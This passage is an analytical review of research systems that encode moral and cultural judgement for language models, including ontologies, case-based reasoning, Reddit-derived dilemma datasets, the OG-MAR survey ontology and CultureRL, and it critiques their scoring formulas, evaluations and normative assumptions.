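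Aijaz (2024), in *Bridging Ethics and AI*, planned a casuist machine in three stages. An ontology would define the concepts, a language model would help fill a dataset and a graph with real dilemmas, and a program would use case-based reasoning to compare each new dilemma with the stored ones.

### The Applied Ethics Ontology

Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2025) describe the finished ontology in *ApplE*. They wrote it in OWL after an applied ethicist had outlined the classes. One module covers ethical theories, principles, issues and domains such as bioethics. The other covers events, in which an active agent does an action that affects a passive agent and has consequences. Each consequence has a severity, a duration and a utility (good, bad or neutral). The active agent also has a moral intention, and the action can uphold or violate principles.

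In their main example, a doctor prescribes a teenager thirty tablets of the opioid OxyContin after dental surgery. This is against policy, but the doctor wants to spare the patient repeated visits and doesn't fully know how addictive the drug is. The patient becomes addicted. The ontology records a mild, short-term good consequence and a significant, long-term bad one. It also records that the prescription upheld beneficence and violated nonmaleficence (the duty to do no harm) and responsibility. A rule then combines numerical scores for these entries:

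```
score = severity × utility × duration
        + intention + principle violated + principle upheld

score < 0  →  the action is morally wrong
```

The rule classifies the prescription as wrong. But it evaluates each consequence separately, so one bad consequence can be enough for it to classify an action as wrong, whatever good the action also does. That could include a surgery that saves a life but leaves a permanent scar. The prescription example also provides little evidence about whether the ontology can produce sound verdicts, because the researchers had already concluded that the doctor was at fault and entered the violated principles themselves.

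The clearer benefit is that people can query the stored cases. A query for the principles the doctor violated returns nonmaleficence and responsibility, and people can also search for actions by a doctor that violate no principle. An auditor could run the same query over thousands of cases, which would be impractical with prose explanations.

### Dilemmas from Reddit

For the second stage, *Moral Compass*, a 2025 benchmark by Aijaz, Batra and colleagues, draws on posts from 28 Reddit forums where people describe a situation and ask whether they are in the wrong. After manual cleaning, 13,576 cases remained. Language models filled in 13 features for each case, including the agents, the action, its consequences, the principles upheld and violated, and a verdict of right, wrong or grey. Five of the features also received a score between −1 and 1. The annotated cases form the Moral Decision Dataset.

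A mapping then turned each column of the dataset into a relation, producing the Moral Decision Knowledge Graph. A row about the opioid case would yield triples such as (case 1, active agent, doctor) and (case 1, severity, significant). One sample query finds every case with a severity score between −0.5 and 0. The conversion adds no moral knowledge, but it makes the dataset easier to search and to link to other data.

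To check the models' work, Aijaz and colleagues compared the scores from five models with human scores on a sample, and the best model, Qwen2.5-7B, was off by 0.2 on average. Eight ethicists rated the summaries, features and scores of 32 cases, and the researchers report that the ethicists agreed relatively well with the model. The ethicists may have agreed more readily because they were rating answers they had been shown, rather than filling in the features themselves. The researchers also found good agreement with the top Reddit comments on 1,000 cases. They concede that 32 cases may be too few to generalise from, and that they can't tell whether the original posts are true.

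### Turning a dilemma into a score

The Ethics Scoring Algorithm adds up three parts of a case:

*EJ(a) = α·C + β·P + γ·I*

*C*, *P* and *I* are the scores for the consequences of action *a*, the principles involved and the agent's intention. The weights α, β and γ depend on the user's or the field's preferred ethical theory. An action is right if the total is above a threshold, wrong if the total is below the negative of that threshold, and grey in between. The threshold is the field's default (0.2 for medical ethics) plus the standard deviation of the three weighted terms.

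Aijaz and colleagues apply this to the trolley problem, treating it as medical ethics. Someone at a lever must let a trolley kill either five people or one:

| | Five die | One dies |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences (weight 0.6) | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Principles (weight 0.3) | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Intention (weight 0.1) | +1 | +1 |
| Total | −0.59 | −0.23 |
| Threshold | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Verdict | Wrong | Grey |

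For the first option, the weighted terms are −0.48, −0.21 and +0.10, which sum to −0.59. The published threshold matches the formula only if one ignores the minus signs. The absolute values 0.48, 0.21 and 0.10 have a standard deviation of 0.20, and adding the default gives 0.40.

Ignoring the signs means that the grey area, which is supposed to capture moral conflict, can shrink when considerations conflict. Suppose all three weights are 0.3. One action scores +1 on consequences and principles but −1 on intention, while another scores +1 on consequences and 0 on the other two. Both total 0.3. The first action's terms are all the same size, so its threshold stays at 0.2 and the action counts as right. The second action's threshold rises to 0.37, so it counts as grey, although none of its scores is negative.

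### Who chooses the numbers

Anyone can follow this arithmetic and change an entry, so the scoring step is easy to audit. But the verdict depends heavily on the weights. If someone gave intention a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, letting five people die would score +0.65, above a threshold of 0.62, and the algorithm would classify it as morally right.

Experts advised on the order of priority for the trolley case and verified default thresholds for 17 fields. This is more open than tuning weights on development data, as Delphi Hybrid does, but ethics gives experts no basis for weighting consequences at 0.6 instead of 0.5. The labels also differ between schemes. *ApplE* links principles to deontology and intention to virtue ethics, while *Moral Compass* does the reverse. A user who wants more deontology would thus increase the weight of principles in *ApplE* but of intention in *Moral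 Compass*.

The scores can contain the whole moral judgement. In a second example, a doctor can save either a close friend or a sworn enemy. Saving the friend gets an intention score of +0.6 and saving the enemy gets −0.8, which is the main reason the first counts as grey and the second as wrong. Many people would consider saving the enemy admirable. The formula can't correct the −0.8 and doesn't explain it.

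Even small errors in a language model's scores matter. If the scores are all 0.2 too high, which is Qwen's average error, the total also rises by about 0.2, as much as the entire default threshold. The researchers tested the algorithm itself only on three versions of the trolley problem, so it is unknown how often its verdicts would match people's on the Reddit cases.

### When similar cases mislead

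For the third stage, Aijaz proposed a vote among precedents. If prescribing an addictive painkiller had been judged unethical in six of the ten most similar cases, the program would reach the same verdict. It could cite those six cases as its reason, and a user could read them and object.

The program measures similarity with word embeddings, the same kind of vectors that led Logic-Explainer to treat a pushing force as physical harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes a strong opioid to a patient with a week to live. The ten nearest cases may all be about overprescribing, because they share most of its vocabulary, and the program would then classify the prescription as wrong. A human casuist would set those cases aside because long-term addiction hardly matters for a dying patient.

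Comparing cases by listed features instead of by wording helps only if the list includes the decisive feature. *Moral Compass* records how severe a consequence is and how long it lasts, but not whether anyone could have foreseen it. For example, two well-meaning doctors might prescribe the same tablets to patients who then become addicted, one because she forgot her patient's history of addiction and the other because his patient lied about having one when asked. The rows for these two cases might differ only under "principles violated", and only if the language model detected the difference. Aijaz and colleagues accept in *ApplE* that the ontology could omit an aspect that would change the decision, although they don't readily expect this. Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* that closeness in meaning to a known case is not enough for an ethical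 decision.

One remedy is to ask in advance which facts would matter. Feng and colleagues held workshops with 20 legal experts, using questions people might ask a chatbot. In a case about a games company that sells its users' data, the experts wanted to know whether children play the games and whether advertisers also collect data. GPT-4 then wrote versions of the case that differed in one such fact, and members of the public would judge how a chatbot should respond to each. If people judge two versions differently, the system has evidence that the changed fact matters. The method would still miss any fact that none of the experts mentions.

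### Precedents that people decided

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether precedents guide a language model better than written rules do. The tasks were deciding whether to remove Reddit comments and rating how toxic social media posts were. The system retrieved the 15 most similar past cases, the model classified each as a genuine precedent or not, and the cases it kept determined the verdict. This step can filter out misleading cases like those about overprescribing.

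In four of five groups, precedents raised accuracy by 21 to 33 percentage points over written guidelines. In the fifth, the forum "Am I the Asshole?", the gain was 11 points and could be due to chance. When human participants did the same tasks, precedents also helped in those four groups, but only if they were binding. People who saw the same cases and then decided freely did no better than people with the guidelines.

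This is good evidence that cases convey standards that a community's written rules leave out. However, accuracy meant matching decisions or ratings from the same group that supplied the precedents, so the group's shared prejudices would count as correct, as in the tests of Delphi Hybrid. The tasks were also narrower than most moral dilemmas.

Professional ethics may suit the method better, because committees publish reasoned decisions. The Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a panel of seven licensed engineers, has issued more than 650 opinions since 1954. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) uses a language model to break down these opinions into nine kinds of component, such as roles, obligations, actions and constraints. An ontology defines each kind, and a person reviews the results. From one opinion about an engineer's use of AI, the system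 extracted more than 130 items, including the obligation to verify designs made with AI, and compared the case with 23 similar precedents.

Separating the components makes a match easier to question, because a committee can see that two cases share a principle but involve different actions. A single similarity score for the whole text doesn't show what the cases have in common. *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) tested the search on 119 cases by counting how often it found the precedents that the board had cited. The search found them at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection, and more often than a search that compared sections of text.

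Random selection is a weak baseline, though. If an opinion cites three of the other 118 cases, a random list of ten would include 0.25 of them on average, so a list that did eight times better would still miss about one of the three. In Rauch (2026), *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, evaluators with engineering training found all five of the system's ways of presenting a case helpful. The system is meant to support a committee, which can notice relevant differences that the nine components do not capture.

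### Whether a graph can correct the model that wrote it

Giving a language model an ontology can make its factual answers more accurate. Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues, in *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, tested this in 2025 with an ontology about pizza that people often use for teaching. They put 51 questions to six models, for example which pizzas have both onion and pepper toppings, with and without the ontology's axioms in the prompt. The table shows how similar the answers were to reference answers, on a scale where 100 means identical in meaning:

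| Model | No ontology | RDF/XML format | Functional format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 39.7 | 34.7 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.5 | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 57.1 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.7 | 60.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.4 | 55.2 | 39.7 |

Llama-3.3-70B answered better with one format and worse with the other, although both express the same axioms. Even with the better format, its score on the six questions that required combining several facts fell from 46 to 36. These models are now old, and newer ones probably process formal notation better. Similarity is also a rough measure, because a wrong answer can resemble the right one. Babaei Giglou and colleagues conclude that ontologies reduce hallucinations without having counted invented facts.

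The result concerns facts about pizza, drawn from an ontology written by people. The ontology contained the answers, so the larger models mostly had to find them. In the Moral Decision Knowledge Graph, a language model supplied the features, the scores and the verdicts. If another model uses the graph, it receives the first model's judgments in a more authoritative form. If both models make the same mistake, such as overlooking what a doctor could have foreseen, the graph will reinforce it.

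Aijaz, Goel and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained a classifier to decide which of 15 ethical theories best fits a case. It was right 89% of the time. But where they could not find enough real cases for a theory, they had DeepSeek write some. They also had DeepSeek score how well each case fitted consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, treated those scores as the true values, and included them among the classifier's inputs. Some of the classifier's accuracy may therefore come from recognising how DeepSeek writes about each theory.

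People can still find some of the errors in a model-written graph by checking its entries against rules they wrote themselves. According to *ApplE*, for example, every morally right action upholds at least one principle. An OWL reasoner would not flag a "right" action with no principle listed, because it treats missing information as unknown and infers that some unlisted principle exists. A query for right actions without a listed principle would find the entry, and a person could correct it. Such checks catch incomplete entries and contradictions, but not the −0.8 for saving an enemy, which breaks no rule in the ontology. Correcting that number requires evidence from outside the model, such as a board's decision or a survey of what people value.

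## A cultural value ontology built from survey answers

*Toward Culturally Aligned LLMs through Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) introduces OG-MAR, which uses a survey to steer a language model towards the values of a given population. Seo, Choi and colleagues developed it because language models learn mostly from Western text and tend to answer everyone from a Western point of view. Delphi's mostly American training data caused a similar problem. A user gives OG-MAR a question and a description of a person, such as their age, sex and country, and the system predicts what that person would answer. A prediction is correct if it matches the person's actual answer, whether or not that answer is morally defensible.

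### From survey answers to relations between values

Seo and colleagues built the ontology from the World Values Survey, which asks people about subjects such as religion, family, politics and trust. They used answers given by 94,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022. The survey's organisers sort the value questions into 12 domains, such as religious values and perceptions of migration. Two PhD researchers in social science and five undergraduates divided these into 64 finer categories, such as "Religious Exclusivism" and "Outgroup Tolerance". The domains and categories make up the ontology's 76 classes.

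OpenAI's o4-mini then summarised each respondent's answers under each class in about 50 tokens. One summary reads "Believes hard work typically leads to success." The model had to base every statement on the respondent's answers and skip any category without answers.

The same model drafted the relations between categories. Experts wrote questions about pairs of domains, such as how ethical values influence perceptions of corruption. The model answered them while looking at the survey answers of one respondent at a time, from a sample of 120 people, 20 from each of six world regions. It had to propose relations that hold in general, each with a cause and an effect, and the prompt told it not to retreat into neutrality on sensitive subjects. The seven reviewers split into two groups, which separately chose the relations worth keeping, compared their choices, and dropped any they still disagreed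 about. That left 150 relations, including these:

```
(Religious Importance, strongly reinforces sense of, Family and Social Duty Attitudes)
(Religious Exclusivism, severely undermines, Outgroup Tolerance)
(National Identity, tends to diminish, Outgroup Tolerance)
(Immigration Effects Perception, significantly reduces, Generalized Trust)
```

These triples are claims about how one attitude affects another, which a psychologist could test, rather than norms. The reviewers considered statistical evidence such as correlations, but the ontology expresses the strength of a relation only in words such as "severely" or "may slightly". The triple about immigration is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether a good or a bad opinion of immigration's effects reduces trust.

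### A question about neighbours

One of the paper's examples comes from the European Values Study, in which people name groups they would not like to have as neighbours. The system has to predict whether a married 48-year-old man with three children, born in Europe, would mention Jews.

A classifier first picks the domains that the question probably belongs to. Within these, the system selects the three categories closest to the question in meaning and retrieves up to three triples for each. In this case, it retrieves the triples about national identity and religious exclusivism, along with some less relevant ones, such as one about wellbeing making people feel safer in their neighbourhood.

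Next, the system finds the five people in the World Values Survey whose demographic descriptions are most similar to the man's: a 48-year-old woman in the United States, two 57-year-old men in the Netherlands, a 55-year-old man in Peru and a 48-year-old man in Tajikistan. Similarity in age and family can therefore count for more than living on the same continent. In another example, about what marriage is for, the five people chosen to represent a 58-year-old woman in China include a man in Canada and a 77-year-old woman in Brazil.

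Each of the five respondents becomes a persona. The language model receives the respondent's demographic details, the relevant value summaries and the triples, and has to answer as that person would. It must write at least 250 words, cite at least two demographic details and explain how it resolved a conflict between values. Only the American persona mentions Jews.

A judge model then receives the five answers, their reasoning and the vote count. It is instructed to choose the answer with the best-supported reasoning and to use the votes only when the evidence is about equal. It concludes that the man would not mention Jews, because most of the personas value tolerance and four of the five gave that answer.

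All five personas cite the triple about national identity and tolerance as a reason, although they disagree about the answer. The Tajik persona explains that its strong national identity and religious exclusivism reduce its tolerance of other groups, but then does not mention Jews. An auditor could not predict which answers would change if this triple were deleted.

### Results on six surveys

Seo and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 cases from surveys in Europe, the United States, China, India, Africa and Latin America. They reduced most questions to a choice between two answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. The four backbone models are small or outdated.

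The best of the simpler methods was one that Seo, Yuan and Bu, in *ValuesRAG*, had introduced earlier. It also finds survey respondents with similar demographics and gives summaries of their values to a language model, but it has no ontology and no personas. The table shows average accuracy in percent, including a version of OG-MAR in which one model reads all the retrieved material and answers directly:

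| Backbone model | No help | ValuesRAG | OG-MAR without personas | OG-MAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 56.4 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56.0 | 57.3 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 49.9 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 47.4 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 63.2 |

The ValuesRAG figure for EXAONE is probably a misprint for 56.1, which is the average of its six regional scores.

OG-MAR beat all five rival methods in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and region. With Gemini, it was more than nine points ahead of ValuesRAG in both China and India. But with Qwen, OG-MAR scored 66.0% for Indian respondents, while Qwen scored 72.2% on its own and 74.5% when the prompt only assigned it a cultural role. With GPT-4o mini, ValuesRAG did better than OG-MAR in the United States, India and Africa.

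Each region counts equally in the average, although Europe has 104 questions, the United States 15 and Latin America only three. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that survey-based tests of cultural alignment are highly sensitive to small choices of method. A lead of half a point with GPT-4o mini therefore means little, but leads of about four to seven points with the other three models are harder to dismiss.

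The system can also go wrong before any persona answers, by assigning a question to the wrong domain. The classifier put 96% of held-out World Values Survey questions in the right domain, but only 34% of the Chinese survey's questions and 54% of the Indian survey's. For a third of the Chinese and European questions, the right domain was not even among its top three guesses. These errors can leave the personas with triples about the wrong subject.

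OG-MAR used more tokens than the other methods tested because five personas each write a short essay before the judge model decides. Seo and colleagues argue that the essays make its reasoning easier to inspect. Nine experts rated a sample of this reasoning from 1 to 5. The average scores ranged from 3.64 for the relevance of the triples to 3.88 for how well the personas used the value profiles. The experts did not rate any other system, so we can't tell from the scores whether the ontology improved the reasoning. The two ratings of the judge model are identical to two decimal places in all six surveys, which suggests that one may be a copy of the other.

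### What the ontology contributes

OG-MAR has no solver. Its judge receives only what the personas wrote about the ontology's triples, so it cannot check their quotations against the originals. Seo and colleagues nonetheless describe the judge as enforcing consistency with the ontology.

Seo and colleagues did not run the obvious test, which is to remove the ontology and leave everything else in place. They varied the number of triples between one and nine, but did not try zero, and found that three worked about as well as any larger number. Their other tests changed the number of respondents or replaced the personas. In one of these, a single model first inferred the person's values and the judge answered from that profile. This scored about one point higher than the full system with GPT-4o mini and three to ten points lower with the other models.

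Comparing OG-MAR without personas to ValuesRAG gives indirect evidence of how useful the triples are. Both methods use information about similar respondents to answer directly, but only OG-MAR also has the triples. If the triples were very useful, it should do clearly better. The two methods scored within about 0.3 points of each other with three of the four models, and OG-MAR without personas was clearly ahead only with Gemini, by 2.9 points. Most of the full system's advantage with Qwen and EXAONE therefore seems to come from the personas. Seo and colleagues take the strong results without personas as a sign that the ontology-based retrieval matters too, but they compare that version with the full system, not with ValuesRAG.

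Neither comparison is exact. All four US scores for the version without personas are multiples of 1/45, which suggests it was tested on only about 45 answers. The full system's scores do not fit that pattern, so the two versions were probably tested on different cases.

*OGDA* (2026), a study from another field, is an example of a better test. It describes an agent that uses an ontology to analyse large collections of data files. The ontology helped much more as a constraint than as optional guidance. A standard agent without the ontology scored 56.4%, an agent that could read the ontology but was free to ignore it scored 60.9%, and the full system, in which the ontology also controlled access to the data, scored 73.0%.

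OG-MAR's triples are only advice and would be hard to turn into constraints. A rule such as "do not lie" can exclude an answer, but the claim that national identity tends to diminish tolerance is compatible with any answer about neighbours, because a tendency has exceptions.

### One ontology for every culture

The same 150 relations apply to a respondent in Peru and one in Tajikistan. This assumes that values influence one another in the same way everywhere, but religious commitment, for example, might go with trust in the government in one country and distrust in another. The review probably made the ontology more uniform, because reviewers dropped the relations they could not agree on, and they were most likely to disagree about relations that hold only in some cultures.

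Besides the ontology, OG-MAR draws cultural knowledge from value summaries that come from real people, and a persona can disregard a relation that doesn't fit. This protects the answers from a bad triple, but it also makes the ontology less important.

In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write out chains of everyday cultural knowledge for five countries. The resulting graphs were better in English than in the local language, even for Chinese, Indonesian and Arabic culture. The shifts in moral verdicts between languages point to the same uneven knowledge. Building a separate graph for each culture from a language model's output carries over this unevenness, whereas survey answers at least come from people in that culture.

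*'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) objects more generally that the usual frameworks and schemas cannot easily capture culture. OG-MAR's categories support this to some extent, since they cover only the survey's topics. The ethical values domain has five categories: dishonest behaviour, moral ambiguity, sexual ethics, state surveillance and violence. No domain has a category for keeping promises, so the ontology could not represent Dana's promise to Mira.

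### Survey answers and concrete dilemmas

All of OG-MAR's tests use survey questions, most of them general. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much a questionnaire reveals about what people value in a particular situation. For its dataset, Re3Culture, more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a questionnaire about Schwartz's ten universal values. They then chose realistic dilemmas in which they thought their culture's values mattered, ranked the values relevant to each dilemma, and wrote a response.

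For pairs of values that a participant had ranked in a dilemma, the questionnaire predicted the order correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measurement error may explain some of this low accuracy, because a language model translated the values people named into Schwartz's ten. But participants' priorities also changed with the subject. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction in dilemmas about law and justice, but gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity in dilemmas about personal life choices. If the World Values Survey has the same limitation, a system that predicted every survey answer could still be a poor guide to a dilemma like Dana's.

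People can also give the same answer for different reasons. A participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean participant cared most about accuracy, while the Chinese participant was concerned with public safety and social order. OG-MAR's accuracy score would not distinguish their answers, although the two might disagree about a true report that caused a panic.

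Yao and colleagues suggest recording people's ranked values together with the situation. Rankings were most similar for dilemmas on the same topic within the same culture, so a system might reuse them for related cases, as a casuist reuses precedents. However, the rankings do not determine a response. A language model judged 95% of the responses compatible with their writers' rankings, but it still judged 85% compatible after the researchers swapped the top two values.

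### Disagreement within a country

Re3Culture also shows that demographic groups within a country differ almost as much as whole countries do. On the questionnaire, groups based on age, gender, region and ethnicity differed by 0.306 on average, and countries by 0.354. Knowing that someone is Japanese therefore reveals less about their values than a map of national cultures would suggest.

When Yao and colleagues asked language models to play members of each culture, the simulated people were less varied than the real ones. They resembled adults under 45 more than older people, and their values were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued. Adding demographic details to the prompt did not remove the imbalance.

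OG-MAR should be less vulnerable to this, because its personas are based on the answers of real individuals. But the judge reduces five opinions to one. In an American example, the question was whether a 41-year-old woman had ever encouraged someone to accept Jesus Christ as their saviour. Two of the personas, both 25-year-old Protestant women in the United States, gave opposite answers. The final answer was "no", after a vote of three to two. The question is also about the woman's past behaviour, which nobody can work out from the values of five strangers.

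Reporting the split would be more honest. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) measures cultural alignment by comparing the share of a population that favours something with the share of a model's responses that favour it. A system that reported such shares could tell a user that opinion in their country is divided. Five personas are too few to estimate the shares reliably, but the system could look them up if the survey contains the question.

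### Training a model on majority answers

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow norms based on a country's most common opinions. They selected 62 questions from the same survey, all on cultural themes, to which different countries gave different dominant answers. For each country, they rewrote the dominant answer to each question as a norm. One of Iraq's norms is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. The researchers sorted the questions into eight clusters, on subjects such as religion, gender roles and work.

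They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, by reinforcement learning. For each training question, the system found the closest cluster, and GPT-4o mini compared the model's answer with the country's norms in that cluster:

| The answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| supports at least one norm and contradicts none | +1 |
| is unrelated or evasive | 0 |
| contradicts any norm | −1 |

Zhao and colleagues tested how closely the model's answers matched the distribution of survey answers in nine countries. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, a single model trained on all nine countries averaged 82.8, compared with 72.5 for the untrained model and 79.5 for a model that had learned from example answers. The norms come from the survey used as the test, so the model may have improved partly by learning the answers. GPT-4o also preferred CultureRL's answers to open-ended questions for most countries,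 but its instructions included the country's norms, so it judged the answers by much the same standard as the reward.

The choice of norms mattered here too. For Iraq, the model scored 86.4 when it was rewarded with reference to a whole cluster. It scored 72.3 when the reward used the five norms most similar to each question, hardly better than the untrained model's 70.8. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that access to cultural knowledge doesn't determine which norms apply to a situation.

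People can read and edit CultureRL's norms before training. After training, the norms are in the model's weights, as with Chakraborty and colleagues' distilled model, so an auditor can't trace an answer back to a norm, and there is no record of conflicts between norms.

### Describing values and endorsing them

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the result by asking whether someone who has cut all ties with their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The model trained on Iraqi norms answers yes, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. A model trained on example answers instead responds that the person might feel conflicted and lists things to consider. Zhao and colleagues prefer the firm answer because it reflects the majority's values.

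But the survey did not ask about people who had cut off their families, perhaps because a parent had abused them. Many Iraqis who believe in caring for parents might accept an exception. The norm also describes what most respondents think, and the person wants to know what to do. An invented argument about Mira shows the missing step:

1. Most people in Mira's country think that a woman must not hide from her partner.
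2. People ought to do what most people in their country think they ought to do.
3. So Mira ought not to hide from Colin.

The argument is logically valid. A survey can support the first premise but not the second, which would have obliged people to support slavery wherever most of their neighbours did. OG-MAR does not need the second premise as long as it only predicts answers. CultureRL's reward works as if that premise were true, because it penalises the model for contradicting the majority. In a system with a solver, someone would have had to write the premise down, and others could then have objected to it.

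One reply is that these systems are tools for describing people. Seo, Yuan and Bu suggest that policymakers could use ValuesRAG to simulate how the public would react to a policy, which requires representing people's values accurately but not approving of them. The question about Jewish neighbours is unobjectionable here, since a researcher may well want to know how common the prejudice is. However, they also propose that campaigning organisations use ValuesRAG to match their users' values and so become more persuasive, which goes beyond describing public opinion.

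Another reply is that a model without cultural guidance still reflects values, mostly those of its Western training data, and an Iraqi user has no more reason to accept these than the views of the Iraqi majority. This is a good reason to inform a model about local values, but not to make it endorse them, because it can explain what most people in a country believe and why, and still mention that others disagree.

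Sometimes, though, what people expect affects what one should do. If everyone in a town takes off their shoes indoors, keeping them on is rude there, even though it would be fine elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues' system adds suggestions about appropriate clothing to advice on sunscreen, the suggestions help a traveller avoid giving offence without implying that people in general ought to dress that way. So the second premise is plausible if it covers only manners. The line between manners and morality may be blurred, but CultureRL's norms on gender roles and moral permissibility clearly go beyond manners. A designer could sort the 62 questions on this basis and let the majority decide only those about manners.
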